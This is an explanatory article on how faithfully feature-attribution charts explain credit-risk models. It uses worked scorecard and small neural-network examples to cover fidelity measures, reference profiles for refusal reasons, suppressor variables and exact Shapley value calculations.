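# How faithful an AI adviser's explanations are: exact attributions for scorecards and estimated Shapley values for neural networks

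## What an AI adviser's explanation claims to show

An AI adviser is a system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems, and many advisers show an explanation next to the prediction. Each input to the model, such as income or a missed payment, is called a feature, and the explanation is often a feature attribution, which lists how much each feature contributed to that prediction as a number. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) ranks feature attribution as by far the most common way to explain opaque models.

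Suppose a loan officer opens an application and reads "73% risk of default". This is a predicted class probability, the number between 0 and 1 (here 0.73) that a classifier gives to one possible outcome, in this case that the borrower will fail to repay. Three bars below the figure show +30 percentage points for a missed payment last year, +15 for a card balance near its limit, and +8 for a short credit history. Added to the model's average prediction for past applicants, 20%, they give 73%. The officer can approve the loan, refuse it or ask for more documents.

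The model that produced that screen could be a scorecard or a neural network. A scorecard gives points for each feature value and adds them up. Lenders have long used scorecards because a person can read the whole model as a table of points. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function after each layer, and training sets the weights to fit past cases. The first layer already mixes the features, so no weight in a later layer applies to missed payments alone.

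With a scorecard, software can read the bars directly from the points. With a neural network, a separate program has to compute them, usually by estimating Shapley values (a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which the features could be revealed). The practice is common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports answers from 118 firms. Among the firms that used AI, 81% applied some explainability method and 64% used Shapley explanations. These figures cover all the firms' uses of AI, from fraud detection to human resources, and the most common type of model was the boosted decision tree rather than the neural network.

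### Three senses of fidelity

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches the model it explains. Researchers measure it in ways that conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to the explanations themselves, because readers can interpret the same list of numbers differently. One reader takes the numbers as forecasts of how the score would change, another as a ranking of the features, and a third as a way of picking out the features that mattered. For a chart like the loan officer's, distinguishing three senses of fidelity is enough.

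Sum fidelity, which the technical literature calls completeness, means that the bars add up to the prediction minus the starting value. The officer can check it with mental arithmetic, but it is a weak test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that methods with completeness built in pass it automatically. With three bars, any two can take arbitrary values as long as the third makes up the difference. If a software fault swapped the labels on the longest and shortest bars, the total would still be 73.

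Definitional fidelity means that each bar equals the quantity its definition specifies. Suppose the exact Shapley values for this applicant are +30, +15 and +8, but the software, which samples only some of the orders, prints +24, +20 and +9. Those bars also add up to 53, so the chart has sum fidelity even though every bar is wrong. The officer could not detect the error from the screen. Someone with access to the model would have to compute the exact values and compare them with the chart.

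The definition includes a choice of starting point, and changing it changes the correct contributions. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that selects the reasons a refused applicant receives. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers measure contributions from a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know where the application fell short. The two profiles would produce different bars even if software computed both sets without error. Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that every feature attribution rests on assumptions, so a chart is hard to interpret unless its assumptions are stated with it.

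Predictive fidelity means that the bars let a reader predict what the model would do with other inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this "agreement", which requires the scores to predict the observed effects of changing the inputs, for a stated family of changes and within a stated tolerance. Both qualifications matter in practice. For example, a chart can be reliable when one input is corrected but fail when two change together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, adds a control by comparing how well observers predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. Without this comparison, the chart would get credit for what an experienced loan officer already knows, for instance that missed payments tend to raise the predicted risk.

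An example from Shanklin and colleagues distinguishes predictive fidelity from the other two senses. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, a scale on which many credit models add the effects of their inputs. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The exact Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of 4 equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use.

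| Factor | Exact Shapley bar | Actual fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The bars in the middle column add up to 9.5, the full gap between this applicant and the reference profile, and each is exactly the Shapley value, so they have both sum fidelity and definitional fidelity. But a reader who treats the credit-use bar as a forecast would expect correcting credit use to divide the odds of default by about 7 (e²), while under the model it would divide them by about 55 (e⁴). A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, which have the longest bars, even though correcting either of the other factors would help this applicant more. If the credit-use entry were a clerical error, the notice would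 give the applicant no reason to check it.

A standard measure called infidelity puts a number on the failure. It is the average, over a chosen set of changes to the input, of

(predicted change − actual change)².

Over the four single corrections in the table, the Shapley bars score (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2, where 0 would be perfect. Only the numbers in the right-hand column would score 0, and they add up to 13.5, which is 4 more than the gap. So for this model no list of four numbers can both add up to the gap and predict the effect of every single correction, and better software cannot change that. The bars can also overstate the effect of a correction. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, the Shapley calculation gives each factor half the penalty, but correcting only one removes none of it.

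### Fidelity to the model and the truth about the borrower

All three senses concern the model, not whether the borrower will default. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, and a system can have either without the other.

Suppose a coding error in the training data swapped the labels on punctual and late payers. The model would learn that punctual payment raises the risk of default, and a faithful chart would show a long bar for "no missed payments". The chart would be valuable even though the model was bad, because any loan officer would see that something had gone wrong. An explanation that matched the officer's expectations, a quality researchers call plausibility, would hide the fault. Sarpong and Commey warn that tests which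 score an attribution against human annotations confuse plausibility with fidelity, since an attribution can agree perfectly with the annotators while the model relies on something else.

Users tend to want the truth about the case. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of screeners who worked with a risk model, found that they mostly wanted information about the case at hand, in their own language and format rather than the model's. A loan officer with the same interest can easily read the +15 for a high card balance as a fact about the borrower, and conclude that paying off the card would make default less likely. But the +15 describes only how the model's output responds to the number in that field. Whether paying off the card would make default less likely is a causal question, which can be answered from a feature attribution only under further assumptions about how the data came about.

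US credit law requires explanations to be faithful to the model. A creditor that refuses an application must give the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a poor model can comply fully. The requirement is still useful because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, one purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, and an unfaithful notice would let a creditor give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

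### Explanations read from the model and explanations computed afterwards

Some explanations come directly from the model. In a scorecard, the points in the bars are the same points that produce the prediction. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is itself the explanation. Other explanations, usually called post-hoc, come from a separate program after the model has made its prediction. Many post-hoc programs work without using the model's inner workings. They send the model chosen inputs, record the outputs and infer the bars from the pattern.

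Whether an explanation is exact or approximate depends more on how it was produced than on the type of model it explains. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on the log-odds scale, can be the lender's actual model, in which case its weights explain the prediction directly. An analyst can also fit one to the outputs of a neural network, and then its weights describe an approximation. Phillips and colleagues use this example. A lender can likewise run a post-hoc program on a scorecard, though it has little reason to. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) repeats a warning that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify.

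Much of the older work on post-hoc explanation built a second, simpler model to imitate the first, and fidelity meant how closely the two agreed. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity this way and measures it with ordinary accuracy scores, treating the opaque model's outputs as the correct answers. An imitation can score well and still give a misleading explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately and yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Yet changing the race entry on a file would not change the original model's prediction.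 The imitation does well on the people already in the data but fails to show what the original model would predict if one input were different, which is what predictive fidelity concerns.

Rudin draws a stronger conclusion, that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. This is true of an explanation meant to stand in for the model on every input, but three bars about one applicant can show exact Shapley values without reproducing the network. The argument still applies to predictive fidelity, since three numbers can hardly be enough to predict everything a neural network would do with other applications.

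### What the person deciding needs from the bars

Suppose the applicant produces a letter in which the bank admits that the missed payment was its own mistake. The officer now wants the model's prediction for the same person without the missed payment. Subtracting the 30-point bar gives 43%, which might fall on the other side of the lender's threshold, but the subtraction is justified only if the explanation has predictive fidelity. If the missed payment and the card balance interact inside the model, running it on the corrected application might return 25% or 60%. Where the adviser allows it, re-entering the application is safer than calculating the answer from the chart.

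At other times the officer knows something that the model may never have received. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of rearrest. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to weigh the two together, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who wrongly believes that the score already accounts for the crime's seriousness will give that seriousness too little weight. Even a plain list of the features, without bars, would help prevent this mistake.

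An unfaithful explanation can therefore lead to a wrong decision, and the person deciding has little chance of noticing. It can also weaken trust calibration, the match between how much a user trusts advice and how likely that advice is to be right. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2016 to 2019 and found only two that varied the fidelity of the explanation. One of them, with 30 participants, found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

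## Why a scorecard's explanation can be exact

Take a lender whose scorecard has three features, each present or absent: a missed payment in the last year (A), short employment (B) and a high repayment burden (C), meaning that loan repayments use up a large part of the applicant's income. The whole model is one line of arithmetic:

log-odds of default = −3 + 1 (if A) + 1 (if B) + 2 (if C)

An applicant with none of the three has log-odds of −3, which is a 4.7% probability of default. An applicant with all three has log-odds of −3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 1, which is a 73.1% probability. The formula for converting log-odds to a probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

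To explain the 73.1%, software can copy the contributions 1, 1 and 2 from the formula. It does not sample or try altered applications, so there is no estimation error. A feature's contribution also does not depend on the other features. For example, a missed payment adds 1 whether the applicant has both a long-held job and low repayments or neither.

On the log-odds scale, these three numbers have all three kinds of fidelity. They add up to the gap of 4 between the two applicants, they match their definition, and each equals the fall in log-odds if the lender corrects that feature alone. The three could not all hold in the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, where two features raised the risk only in combination. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) points out that many explanation techniques approximate a model's behaviour by a sum of this kind. The scorecard is already such a sum,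 so explaining it this way requires no approximation.

### Points that are the model and points that approximate it

Whole numbers like these often come from rounding. Whether the rounding makes an explanation inexact depends on which numbers the lender uses to decide. Suppose a logistic regression fitted to past loans gave −3.2 + 1.4A + 0.6B + 1.9C, and an analyst rounded it to the scorecard above. If the lender decides with the rounded points, those points are the model, and an explanation read from them is exact, even though the rounding may have reduced accuracy.

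If the lender keeps using the decimal weights to decide but prints the whole numbers for its loan officers, the explanation is only approximate. An applicant with all three features then has log-odds of 0.7 in the real model, a probability of 66.8%, while the printed points give 73.1%. The printed points also give a missed payment and short employment equal weight, although the real model gives the missed payment more than twice as much. The lender could make the explanation exact by printing 1.4, 0.6 and 1.9 instead.

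The mismatch can be much larger when the points come from a different kind of model. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues used a logistic regression as a stand-in to explain a neural network with the same 30 inputs. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored between 348 and 563 on the logistic regression. For 95% of consumers, the two models' main reasons for losing points differed in content or order. The researchers work for Equifax, the credit bureau that sells the network. Because they counted even a change of order as a mismatch, the 95% overstates how often the stand-in would have seriously misled someone. Some differences were serious, though. One consumer's top reason under the stand-in was high use of a bank card, which was not among the network's top four.

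### The reference behind each contribution

The contributions 1, 1 and 2 compare the applicant with someone who has none of the three features. A lender could also compare the applicant with the average applicant. If 20% of applicants have a missed payment, that feature adds 0.2 to the log-odds on average. Short employment, at 30%, adds 0.3, and a high repayment burden, at 25%, adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The average log-odds are therefore −2, and the applicant's contributions relative to that average are 0.8, 0.7 and 1.5.

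These numbers are just as exact. They are also the Shapley values of the log-odds when each unknown feature counts at its average, because the log-odds are a sum and the order in which features are revealed doesn't change what each one adds. But their meaning has changed, because absent features now contribute too. Having no missed payment, for example, contributes −0.2. For an applicant whose only risk feature is short employment, the three contributions are −0.2, +0.7 and −0.5. They sum to zero because that applicant's log-odds are exactly average.

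McBurnett and colleagues describe "points below maximum" as an industry-standard way of choosing the reasons for a refusal in credit scoring. The reference is the best possible value of each feature. The lender multiplies the difference between that value and the applicant's by the feature's coefficient, then ranks the results. In the example, the best value for each feature is its absence, so the applicant has lost 1, 1 and 2 points, and the high repayment burden ranks first.

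When an applicant is compared with the best possible profile, no feature can count in their favour, and almost everyone has lost points somewhere. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* tells people with very high scores that their negative reasons generally reflect features where they are "just shy of getting maximum points". VantageScore's *Did You Know* says that its models give reasons to everyone without a perfect score. A listed reason may be trivial, so the reader needs to see how many points the applicant lost for it.

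McBurnett and colleagues prefer to explain a refusal by comparing the consumer's score with the maximum rather than the average. In their example, a consumer with a score of 600 is 75 points below an average of 675 and 250 below a maximum of 850. Some contributions measured from the average are positive and others negative, which they argue makes it hard to tell the consumer why the lender refused. They also hold that an explanation should not use other consumers' data.

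US regulation does not go that far. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that governs refusal notices, names two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. The other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but its summary lists no changes to how reasons are chosen (CFPB, 2026).

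The two approved methods can give very different results even on this small scorecard. Suppose the lender accepts applicants with log-odds up to −1. Applicants exactly at the limit have either only a high repayment burden or both a missed payment and short employment. Suppose three-quarters of them have only the high burden, which is close to the share implied by the percentages above if the three features occur independently. The average contributions at the limit are then 0.25 for a missed payment, 0.25 for short employment and 1.5 for a high repayment burden. Subtracting these from 1, 1 and 2 gives the last row of the table.

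| Reference | Its log-odds | Missed payment | Short employment | High repayment burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible profile | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of all applicants | −2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average of applicants at the pass mark | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |

The repayment burden drops from first place to last when measured from the pass mark. A notice with room for two reasons would omit it, even though it is the only feature whose correction alone would get this applicant accepted. This happens because the reference averages two unlike groups. The applicant is worse only on the burden than a borderline applicant with a missed payment and short employment, but worse on those other two features than one who has the burden alone. Either comparison would be useful, but their average is not. Shanklin and colleagues' case for a reference near the approval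 threshold is therefore stronger for a specific borderline profile than for an average of several.

The lender could list all three features, since the commentary discourages only notices with more than four reasons. The first row is the right one to show a loan officer who wants to know what a correction would do, because removing the repayment burden lowers the log-odds by 2 whichever reference the lender uses for its notices.

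### Why the points do not add up as percentages

The points add up only on the log-odds scale. If the applicant with all three features proves that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0 and the probability of default from 73.1% to 50%, a drop of 23.1 percentage points. For someone whose only risk feature is a missed payment, the same correction takes the log-odds from −2 to −3 and the probability from 11.9% to 4.7%, a drop of 7.2 points. Both corrections divide the odds of default by e, about 2.7. The probability falls by different amounts because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

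A chart in percentage points, like the loan officer's in the previous section, therefore cannot be copied from a table of points and needs a further calculation, such as the Shapley values of the probability. Its starting value also changes. The average log-odds of −2 correspond to 11.9%, but the average predicted probability is 16.2% if the three features occur independently.

The officer can ignore the complication when deciding whether to accept or refuse, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. A log-odds limit of −1 is the same rule as a probability limit of 26.9%. After the bank's letter, the officer subtracts 1 from the total of 1 and gets 0, which is still above the limit. If the interest rate depends on the probability of default, the officer should correct the total first and then convert it to a probability.

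### Curves and pairs of features

Income and account age take many values, so a realistic model needs more than a list of present and absent features. It can still be a sum. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general form of an additive model as

output = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where f₀ is a constant and each of the other functions depends on one feature. *Additive Models Explained* lists three common ways of building the functions: splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces; neural additive models, which use a separate neural network for each feature; and explainable boosting machines, which use sets of decision trees. A neural additive model can be explained as exactly as a scorecard, whatever happens inside each network, because no network receives more than one feature.

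Income's contribution is then the height of the income curve at the applicant's value minus its height at the reference value. The height alone is arbitrary, because raising the whole curve by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a credit model from step-shaped curves, using about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines. One of its features is a risk rating from an outside source, on which higher values are safer. An applicant with a rating of 33 receives

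0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799

points of risk. An applicant rated 81 or above receives only the last term, −1.094, so the first applicant is 2.893 points from the best possible result. That figure is no guide to what a modest improvement would achieve. Going from 33 to 63 changes nothing, because every rating below 64 is on the same step, and going from 63 to 64 removes 0.782 points. To see this, the officer needs the curve as well as the bar. The model also has a second layer, which combines scores for groups of related features, so the 1.799 is the rating's exact contribution to its group's score.

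Some additive models include terms for pairs of features. *InstaSHAP* notes that people still regard these models as interpretable, since each pair's function fits on a heatmap. Suppose the scorecard adds 1 more when a missed payment and a high repayment burden occur together. The applicant with all three features now has log-odds of 2, or 88.1%. A chart with four bars, showing 1, 1 and 2 for the single features and 1 for the pair, is exact. A lender who wants only three bars has to divide the pair's point between the two features, and the model does not determine how. The Shapley calculation splits it equally, giving 1.5 for the missed payment and 2.5 for the burden. Each of these two bars understates the effect of correcting that feature alone, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues.

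Keeping the fourth bar does not remove every choice, since there is more than one way to write the same model. With A, B and C equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the formula −3 + A + B + 2C + AC is identical to

−3.05 + 1.25A + B + 2.2C + (A − 0.2)(C − 0.25)

Both versions give every applicant the same prediction, but in the second, the pair's bar for this applicant is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 instead of 1, and the bars for the missed payment and the burden grow to 1.25 and 2.2. Subtracting the averages, 0.2 and 0.25, is a common convention because it moves as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature terms. A lender that reports pair terms should state which convention it uses.

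### Correlated features and suppressor variables

A contribution can be exact without being a cause of default, and correlated inputs make contributions even harder to read as facts about borrowers. For example, several features can record the same event. myFICO notes that one missed payment may produce separate reasons for how recent it was, how severe it was and how many accounts were affected. If the missed payment was recorded in error, the officer has to correct all of those features, and in an additive model the total effect is the sum of the separate changes.

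A feature can have a large exact contribution without being related to default. Suppose a lender wants to know how much old debt applicants carry on their credit cards, but the reported balance also includes the current month's purchases, which are unrelated to old debt and to default. A model given both the balance and the purchases can recover the old debt by subtraction, adding 1 point of risk for every $1,000 of balance and subtracting 1 for every $1,000 of purchases. For an applicant with a $5,000 balance that includes $3,000 of purchases, the contributions are +5 and −3. The −3 is exact, and removing the purchases field would make the model worse, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude that applicants who spend more default less often.

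Statisticians call a feature like the purchases field a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a minimal example with two inputs. The first is x₁ = z + η, where z determines the outcome and η is a disturbance, and the second is x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ predicts the outcome no better than chance, but subtracting it from x₁, with weights 1 and −1, recovers z exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which a diagnostic marker has different normal levels in men and women. A model that also receives the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately than from the marker alone.

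The same paper concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and it cites Rudin among those who hold it. That conclusion is too strong for the scorecard. Its points correctly show what the model did with each input, even when one of the inputs is a suppressor. They don't show which inputs, taken alone, are related to default. To find out whether spending is, the lender has to compare default rates in the data among applicants with high and low spending. Switching to a post-hoc method would not help much, because *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular attribution methods also give importance to suppressors, and that for linear models several of them reproduce the weights.

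US refusal notices must match the model, so the Regulation B commentary requires a lender to disclose a principal factor it scored, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Congress also hoped the notices would teach refused applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. If the model contains a suppressor, an accurate notice can still mislead applicants about how to raise their scores. For example, a refused applicant with a $5,000 balance and no recent purchases could receive "low card spending" as a reason. If the applicant then spent another $1,000 on the card, the balance and the purchases would both rise by $1,000, and the score would not change.

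Lenders can prevent such reasons by restricting the model. Chen and colleagues, for example, constrain their curves so that predicted risk can only rise, or only fall, as certain features increase. If higher spending were never allowed to lower the predicted risk, the purchases field would get a weight of zero. The odd reason would disappear from the notices, but the model could no longer distinguish old debt from this month's purchases.

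## The Shapley value of a predicted probability

A neural network can give an applicant the same prediction as a scorecard, but it has no points that software could copy into a chart. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a very small network that uses the same three features: a missed payment (A), short employment (B) and a high repayment burden (C).

log-odds of default = −3 + 2C + 2 max(0, A + B − 1)

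The expression max(0, A + B − 1) is a hidden unit, the building block of a neural network. It adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. For an applicant with all three features, the unit outputs 1, so the log-odds are −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 and the probability of default is 73.1%, the same as under the scorecard.

Unlike A and B, C bypasses the hidden unit and so keeps its own term in the log-odds. A missed payment (A) has a weight of 1 in the hidden unit, but it adds 2 to the log-odds if the applicant also has short employment and nothing otherwise. If a missed payment is the applicant's only risk feature, the probability of default is 4.7% under the network and 11.9% under the scorecard.

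With a single hidden unit, a person can still see all this in the formula. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses an example credit network with ten features and three layers of 35, 15 and 5 units. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that models like this perform so many operations that nobody can work out a feature's role by examining the parameters. A lender who wants one bar per feature therefore needs a rule for dividing the features' joint effects among them.

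### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953, for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's Shapley value is how much the profit rises when that employee arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

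For a model, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only those features are known. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. For A in the lender's network, it is 1/3 when neither other feature is known, 1/6 when only B is, 1/6 when only C is, and 1/3 when both are.

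The formula does not define v, and a network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. A simple solution is to treat every feature outside S as absent. Then v(S) is the prediction for an applicant who has only the features in S, and the reference is an applicant with none of the three features. The table gives all eight coalition values for the network and, for comparison, for the scorecard.

| Known features | Network: log-odds | Network: probability | Scorecard: log-odds | Scorecard: probability |
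|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 4.7% | −3 | 4.7% |
| A | −3 | 4.7% | −2 | 11.9% |
| B | −3 | 4.7% | −2 | 11.9% |
| C | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% |
| A, B | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% |
| A, C | −1 | 26.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| B, C | −1 | 26.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| A, B, C | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 73.1% |

Under the network, learning of the missed payment changes the probability only if short employment is already known. The change is 22.2 percentage points if B alone is known and 46.2 if B and C both are. The Shapley value of A is therefore

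(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 22.2) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 46.2) = 19.1 points.

B has the same value, because the network treats A and B alike. Learning of the high repayment burden adds 22.2 points unless A and B are both already known, in which case it adds 46.2. The burden's Shapley value is therefore (2/3 × 22.2) + (1/3 × 46.2) = 30.2 points. The three bars of 19.1, 19.1 and 30.2 add up to 68.4, the gap between 4.7% and 73.1%.

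These numbers have no estimation error because the calculation used every coalition. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values for models with many features.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Stated for features, they are:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
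- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition have equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of other value functions, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those functions.

The network's log-odds illustrate why these conditions leave only one answer. The log-odds are −3 when no feature is known. Knowing C adds 2, and knowing both A and B adds another 2. A and B add nothing to C's 2, so by the dummy axiom C receives all of it. C adds nothing to the other 2, and A and B contribute to it identically, so by symmetry and efficiency they receive 1 each. Linearity lets us add the attributions for the two parts, which gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which likewise splits any value function into parts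 that each depend on whether all the features in one particular set are known.

Sarpong and Commey credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with applying the Shapley value to individual predictions before the current software existed. In work published in 2010 and 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided the difference between a model's expected output and its actual prediction among the feature values. The now familiar name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which showed that six existing explanation methods all produce attributions of the same additive form.

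Lundberg and Lee used different axioms. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They claimed that consistency made the symmetry axiom unnecessary. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. We can also see the problem by always revealing the features in the order A, B, C, which makes the network's log-odds contributions 0, 2 and 2. This rule is consistent and its values add up correctly, but A gets nothing and B gets 2 although they have the same effect on the network's output. The gap in the theorem doesn't affect the Shapley formula or the values that software computes from it.

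### Log-odds, probability or decision

The same calculation works on any number the model produces. For the scorecard's probability, it gives 16.4, 16.4 and 35.5 points, which again sum to 68.4 before rounding. For the log-odds, it gives 1, 1 and 2 under both models. The lender could also explain the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The results below use the earlier limit, where the lender accepts applicants with log-odds up to −1.

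| Output explained | Scorecard: A, B, C | Network: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Probability (points) | 16.4, 16.4, 35.5 | 19.1, 19.1, 30.2 |
| Refusal | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The two models have the same log-odds chart, even though correcting the missed payment alone lowers the log-odds by 1 under the scorecard and by 2 under the network. The models differ most clearly in the refusal row. The three features share the refusal equally under the network because correcting any one of them would get the applicant accepted, whereas under the scorecard only correcting the repayment burden would do so.

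The sizes differ between scales because converting log-odds to a probability creates new joint effects. In the network, C alone raises the probability by 22.2 points, and A and B together raise it by the same amount. All three together raise it by 68.4 points, so about 24 points appear only when all three are present. The Shapley formula splits these equally among the three features. Even the scorecard, which has no joint effects in log-odds, has some in probability.

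The scale can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose the network's weight on C were 1.2 instead of 2. The high repayment burden would rank first in log-odds, where the contributions would be 1, 1 and 1.2, but last in probability, where they would be 17.3, 17.3 and 15.7 points. This is because the missed payment and short employment together raise the log-odds in a single jump of 2. The probability curve steepens as the log-odds rise towards zero, so one large jump raises the probability more than steady steps of the same average size.

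On a scorecard with a single reference case, two features that both raise the risk cannot swap ranks in this way, because the one with more points raises the probability more in every coalition. They can swap when the reference is an average over many people. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases from a logistic regression with two independent features. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the most important feature differed between the log-odds and probability explanations in 3.5% of cases with average log-odds of 0, and in 5.5% with average log-odds of 1. At least one feature had opposite signs in the two explanations in 6.5% and 10.7% of cases, respectively. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the explanations almost always agreed, because the probability curve is nearly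 straight over so short a range.

The scorecard shows how the signs can differ between log-odds and probability. For the applicant whose only risk feature was short employment, the log-odds contributions measured from the average summed to zero. In probability they must sum to −4.3 points, the gap between that applicant's 11.9% and the average of 16.2%. The same applicant, scored by the same model, therefore looks average in the log-odds chart but safer than average in the probability chart.

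Nair and colleagues prefer to explain log-odds, because credit models tend to be simpler on that scale. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the lender uses, which is the decision when accepting or refusing applicants and the probability when estimating default rates. They acknowledge that because a decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can have very different bars. The loan officer who has to make the decision sees "73% risk of default", and a chart in percentage points at least explains that number.

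### Predictions with more than two outcomes

Some advisers choose among several outcomes. A lender's network might compute one score each for "repays on time", "pays late" and "defaults", and then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of outcome k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all outcomes)

Every probability depends on every score. Suppose an applicant differs from the reference only in having short employment, which lowers the score for repaying on time from 2 to 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

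| Outcome | Reference: score | Reference: probability | Applicant: score | Applicant: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 2 | 66.5% | 1 | 42.2% |
| Pays late | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 42.2% |
| Defaults | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 15.5% |

Since only one feature differs, its Shapley value is the whole change, which is 0 for the default score and +6.5 percentage points for the default probability. Short employment makes default more likely in this model only by lowering the score of another outcome, so a chart of the default score would not show this effect.

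Published definitions differ on which number to explain. Sarpong and Commey use the score of one class before softmax, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the probability of one class. Explaining one class's score leaves out a feature's effect on the other classes' scores, so it can show an effect where the probability doesn't change. For example, a feature that added 1 to all three scores would have a bar of +1 for default but would not change any probability.

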